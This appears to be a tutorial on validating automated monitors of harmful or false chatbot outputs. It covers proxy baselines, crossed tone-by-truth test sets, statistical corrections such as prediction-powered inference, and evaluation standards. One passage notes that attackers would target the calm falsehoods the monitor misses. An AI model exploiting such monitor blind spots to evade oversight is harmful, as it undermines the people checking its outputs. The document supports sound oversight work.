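The company then tests a rule that flags every emotional answer and no others. The rule is right about 880 answers, the same number as a program that never flags anything. It catches 80 false answers, as many as the monitor, and raises 80 false alarms. The more complex monitor improves on the rule only by raising 20 fewer false alarms.

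The right baseline depends on the suspected proxy. The baseline could use a publisher's name, the length of an answer or, for a probe, the instruction the model received. For a fact-checking program, it could use the search results without the claim.

If a baseline that uses only the proxy does as well as the detector, the test gives no evidence that the detector has learned anything beyond the proxy. The detector may still be using something else, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. Even a detector that beats the baseline may not track the truth, since it may have learned a second proxy.

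### Build a crossed test set and report each cell

The company can learn more by dividing the same 1,000 answers by tone as well as truth:

| Type of answer | Answers | Flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and false | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Calm and false | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Emotional and true | 80 | 44 | 45% |
| Calm and true | 800 | 16 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 90% |

The monitor misses 36 of the 40 calm falsehoods and flags more than half of the emotional truths. These failures hardly lower the overall accuracy because the monitor is nearly always right about the 800 answers that are calm and true.

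The table also provides discriminant evidence that a single accuracy figure could not, because it separates the effect of tone from that of truth. An emotional tone raises the flag rate from 10 to 95 per cent among false answers and from 2 to 55 per cent among true ones. Falsehood raises it from 2 to 10 per cent among calm answers and from 55 to 95 per cent among emotional ones. So the monitor responds to falsehood, but much more to tone.

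The 10 per cent figure comes from only 40 calm falsehoods, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 23 per cent. A crossed test set narrows this range by including equal numbers, say 250, of each combination of tone and truth. Builders can write a calm and an emotional version of every claim, as researchers have done for misinformation detectors, and have people check that the facts stayed the same. If the monitor's rates for each combination stayed the same, its accuracy on this set would be 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the tone rule.

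The monitor's accuracy depends on the mixture of answers it checks. It is 62 per cent for an artificial mixture and 90 per cent for last month's. The cell figures are more useful because the company can combine them in whatever proportions it expects. Suppose a new version of the chatbot also gives 120 false answers in 1,000, but 100 of them are calm. With the same cell rates, the monitor would catch only 29 of the 120, and its accuracy would fall to 85 per cent, lower than if it never flagged anything.

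A crossed test exposes only the proxies its builders thought to vary. A monitor that passes this test may still depend on topic, or it may react to traces left by the rewriting.

Builders should sometimes keep a proxy they find. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that corrects a language model's preference for long answers. On a set of news summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of quality, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 0.52 to 0.43. Tone might likewise be useful in a detector that also has better evidence, and the crossed table shows whether the detector has it.

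### Hold out publishers, topics and dates, then repeat

Detectors can lose much of their accuracy on publishers missing from their training data, so the test set should include some of these, along with new topics and articles published after the training data ends. Verhoeven's team recommends testing on six kinds of unseen material: periods, events, topics, publishers, political leanings and types of misinformation. In their own tests, detectors did worse on new classes of publisher than on unseen years from the same publishers, so testing only on later dates would have missed most of the problem.

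These tests reveal shortcuts that stop working in new settings. They do not detect a faulty proxy label or a shortcut that holds throughout the data, such as "anti-vaccine means false".

Test results also go out of date. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023), in *ValiTex*, advise researchers to validate a text measure every time they use it in a new setting. They avoided commercial classifiers that run on another company's servers, because the owner can change the model without anyone noticing. Rerunning the detector on the same labelled items will reveal such a change, but detecting a change in what people write requires a fresh random sample with new direct labels.

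*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a daily sample, and Pinterest keeps checking those labels against human judgements. When the estimate jumps, the company labels the same items again and sends the ones that most influence the estimate to experts before concluding that harm has increased.

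### Correcting a proxy with a small direct sample

A company often wants to know how common harm is, and a detector that is poor at judging single outputs can still help with that. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of cheap predictions with a small set of direct labels. Let f be 1 if the monitor flags an output and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the output is really harmful. Then

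corrected rate = (average of f over all N outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n labelled outputs)

The first term is the monitor's flag rate. The second estimates how much that rate overstates the harm.

Suppose a monitor flags 12 per cent of a million outputs, and people label a random 1,000 of them directly:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 850 | 880 |
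| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the sample, false alarms add 10 percentage points to the flag rate and misses subtract 3. The corrected rate is therefore 12 − (10 − 3) = 5 per cent. Its 95 per cent margin of error depends on the variances of f − Y and f:

1.96 × √(0.125/1,000 + 0.106/1,000,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

The direct labels alone also give 5 per cent, with a margin of only 1.96 × √(0.0475/1,000), or about 1.4 points, so adding a million predictions has made the estimate less precise.

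To see why, rearrange the formula:

corrected rate = (harm rate in the sample) + (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

The formula overcorrects whenever a sample contains too many or too few flagged outputs by chance. If 13 per cent of the sample is flagged instead of 12, the formula subtracts a full percentage point from the estimated rate of harm. But only about 17 per cent of flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 3 per cent of the rest, so the extra point of flagged outputs raises the rate of harm by only about 0.13 points.

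With a good monitor, the effort would be worthwhile. Suppose the monitor flags 5.5 per cent of outputs, false alarms make up 1 per cent of all outputs, and misses make up 0.5 per cent. The corrected rate is again 5 per cent, but the margin of error is now under 0.8 points. Getting the same margin from direct labels alone would take more than 3,000 labels.

### Giving a weak proxy less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix the overcorrection by multiplying the adjustment by a weight:

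λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much harm and flags rise together. For the weak monitor, λ = 0.014 / (1.001 × 0.106), or about 0.13, the same as before, so the method now subtracts the right amount. The margin becomes 1.32 points, compared with 1.35 for the direct labels alone. The monitor's flags correlate with harm at only 0.20, and the method saves the square of that correlation, about 4 per cent of the labels. The company could have got the same precision by labelling 41 more outputs.

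The paper's weighted method is guaranteed to improve on direct labels alone only for large samples, although the paper presents it as always doing so. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out this limit in *No Free Lunch*. The method has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and a bad estimate adds error. For data that follow a bell curve, they prove that the predictions help only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). At a correlation of 0.20, that takes at least 28 labels. This is only a rough guide for a monitor, because yes/no labels don't follow a bell curve.

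They also note that survey statisticians have long known the basic formula as the difference estimator. The new part is that language models can supply predictions for almost any question at low cost.

The gain also depends on how common the harm is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which uses a related correction, finds the largest advantage over human labels when about half of the answers are correct, but most harms that a monitor looks for are much rarer than that.

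### Choosing which outputs to label

Basic prediction-powered inference needs a random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) lists labels missing for a non-random reason as one of the conditions under which the method fails. For example, if reviewers label only flagged outputs, the sample omits the 30 harmful outputs that the monitor missed, and the estimated rate is 2 per cent instead of 5.

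Design-based supervised learning relaxes this requirement. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, let researchers label some kinds of text more often than others, as long as they know each text's chance of selection and no chance is zero. Every text then gets a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a model's prediction of the direct label, π is the text's chance of being selected for labelling, and R is 1 if someone labelled it and 0 otherwise. Suppose g is 0.17 for every flagged output and people label one flagged output in ten. An unlabelled output keeps the value 0.17. A labelled one gets 8.47 if it is harmful and −1.53 if it is harmless. These values aren't meaningful for single outputs, but their average estimates the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. If people label 10 out of 100 flagged outputs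 and find 2 harmful, the 100 values average 0.20, which is the harmful share of the labelled outputs.

With the weak monitor, it is best to use about 220 of 1,000 labels on flagged outputs, compared with the 120 that a random sample would contain. The margin then falls to 1.27 points, a saving of about 12 per cent of the labels instead of 4. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the general rule of collecting more human ratings where the automatic ones predict them poorly.

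Egami's team tested the method with a language model's labels on existing datasets. On 500 texts labelled for misinformation, the model was right 77.6 per cent of the time. Its uncorrected labels gave a misinformation rate that was off by 9 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true rate in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Correcting them with 100 direct labels removed the bias, and the interval then contained the true rate in 96 per cent of trials. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 direct labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was right only 56.6 per cent of the time, adding its labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

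The correction is still needed when labels are more accurate. In a simulated regression, 95 per cent intervals based on labels that were 90 per cent accurate contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

Neither method improves the monitor's classification of individual outputs. Both require the labelled outputs to come from the same collection as the rest, so a correction may not fit outputs from a later month.

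### What a weak proxy is good enough for

The weak monitor is still useful for ranking. Reviewers with time for 1,000 outputs would find about 167 harmful ones if they read flagged outputs, compared with 50 if they read a random sample. A proxy is good enough for this job if it saves reviewers time and nothing happens to an output before a person sees it. The reviewers should also check some random unflagged outputs.

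If the company automatically blocked every flagged output, it would block 120,000 in every million outputs, 100,000 of them harmless, and would still let 30,000 harmful ones through. According to Kane, automatic blocking needs evidence that few of the blocked outputs are harmless, and this monitor is far from meeting that standard.

The company shouldn't report the flag rate as its harm rate, because the flag rate is more than twice the true rate here. It can report the corrected rate instead. Pinterest follows the same principle when it samples content. It uses risk scores to make some content more likely to be sampled, but never as labels, and it weights the estimate to undo their influence.

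Rare harms make false alarms especially damaging to such a report. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that accounts for 0.1 per cent of views. If the labelling model wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of harmless content, about half of everything it flags is harmless. With good estimates of recall and the false positive rate, a company can use the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

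The weak monitor has a recall of 40 per cent and a false positive rate of 10.5 per cent, and the formula again gives 5 per cent.

Certifying that a system is safe requires the strongest evidence, because the company has to show that little harm gets past the monitor even when someone is trying to evade it. A random sample of past outputs is weak evidence of this, since attackers will look for the calm falsehoods that the monitor misses. A low flag rate isn't evidence of safety until someone has measured the monitor's recall.

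### When people dispute the direct labels

All of these corrections treat direct labels as the truth, but people disagree about what is harmful. A sceptic could say that the corrections only replace one proxy with another, the labellers' opinions.

How serious this is depends on how well labellers agree. In the Bluesky study, two researchers judging whether posts were safe had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81. For the kinds of misleading language in *Machine Bullshit*, the figure was at most 0.18. Suppose two people each label 1,000 outputs and each call 50 harmful. With an agreement of 0.81, both would call about 41 of the same outputs harmful, compared with about 11 at 0.18.

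The company can report the harmful share of outputs as a range, from the share both labellers call harmful to the share at least one does. This range is 4.1 to 5.9 per cent in the first case and 1.1 to 8.9 per cent in the second. More labels will not narrow the second range, because the labellers disagree about what counts as harmful. The company has to return to its definition and settle more boundary cases, or split the target into narrower ones.

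So the objection is right about some targets, but it doesn't favour the proxy. The scores of a monitor trained on disputed labels are also open to dispute, and a single score hides the disagreement that direct labels from two people would at least reveal.

Using a language model as the labeller doesn't resolve disagreements over labels either. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. That makes it a cheap extra labeller, but its labels are about as open to dispute as a person's. The paper also cites a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 but could reliably distinguish only three levels of quality, so labels such as "harmful", "borderline" and "harmless" may lose little compared with a finer scale.

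### Checklists and standards

Social scientists who measure things like sexism or ideology from text have the same problem. *ValiText* (Birkenmaier, 2024) describes a tool with separate checklists for word lists, trained classifiers, prompted language models and topic models. The checklists cover substantive evidence (the theory behind the measure), structural evidence (how the model works and where it errs) and external evidence (how the scores relate to independent information).

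The tutorial fills in the form for a 2021 study of sexism detectors. The researchers based their labels on four aspects of sexism from earlier literature. They also made small edits that turned sexist sentences into non-sexist ones, and detectors trained on these edited sentences relied on more general features. For external evidence, the researchers compared the detectors with human labels. Two further steps on the form, comparison with surrogate labels and prediction of a real-world outcome, are marked "Not provided" by the KODAQS Toolbox, which hosts the tool.

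A form like this helps expose gaps, because researchers seldom say what their checks are for. In an earlier review, Birkenmaier's team found that researchers stated what kind of evidence a validation step provided for only 9 per cent of the steps they reported. But researchers fill in the form themselves and may judge their own work leniently. The external-evidence sheet also doesn't include a check for whether the score tracks a related construct, so a tone detector could do well on it if tone and the target were correlated in the human test set.

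*Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) raises a related criticism, that ValiText doesn't check whether a measure takes account of the parts of the concept it is meant to measure. One of its examples is a language model that labels students' notes for original argument. Recognising an original argument requires comparing the note with the text the student was reading, but the model was instructed to look for certain vocabulary.

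Governments have begun to write similar advice for AI evaluation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and state what they leave out. It warns that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score, "unintentionally privileging proxy measures", and recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluation results are valid and reproducible.

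In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026. In August, NIST published the first draft of a separate, general framework for evaluating AI systems. The framework sets out four stages for designing an evaluation around the concepts an organisation wants to measure, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

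These documents mostly concern tests of AI models before or between uses. The NAAIMES guidance mainly covers capabilities and excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A company checking a monitor on live outputs can use the guidance's advice on definitions and representative samples, but it has to design the crossed tests and set the schedule itself.
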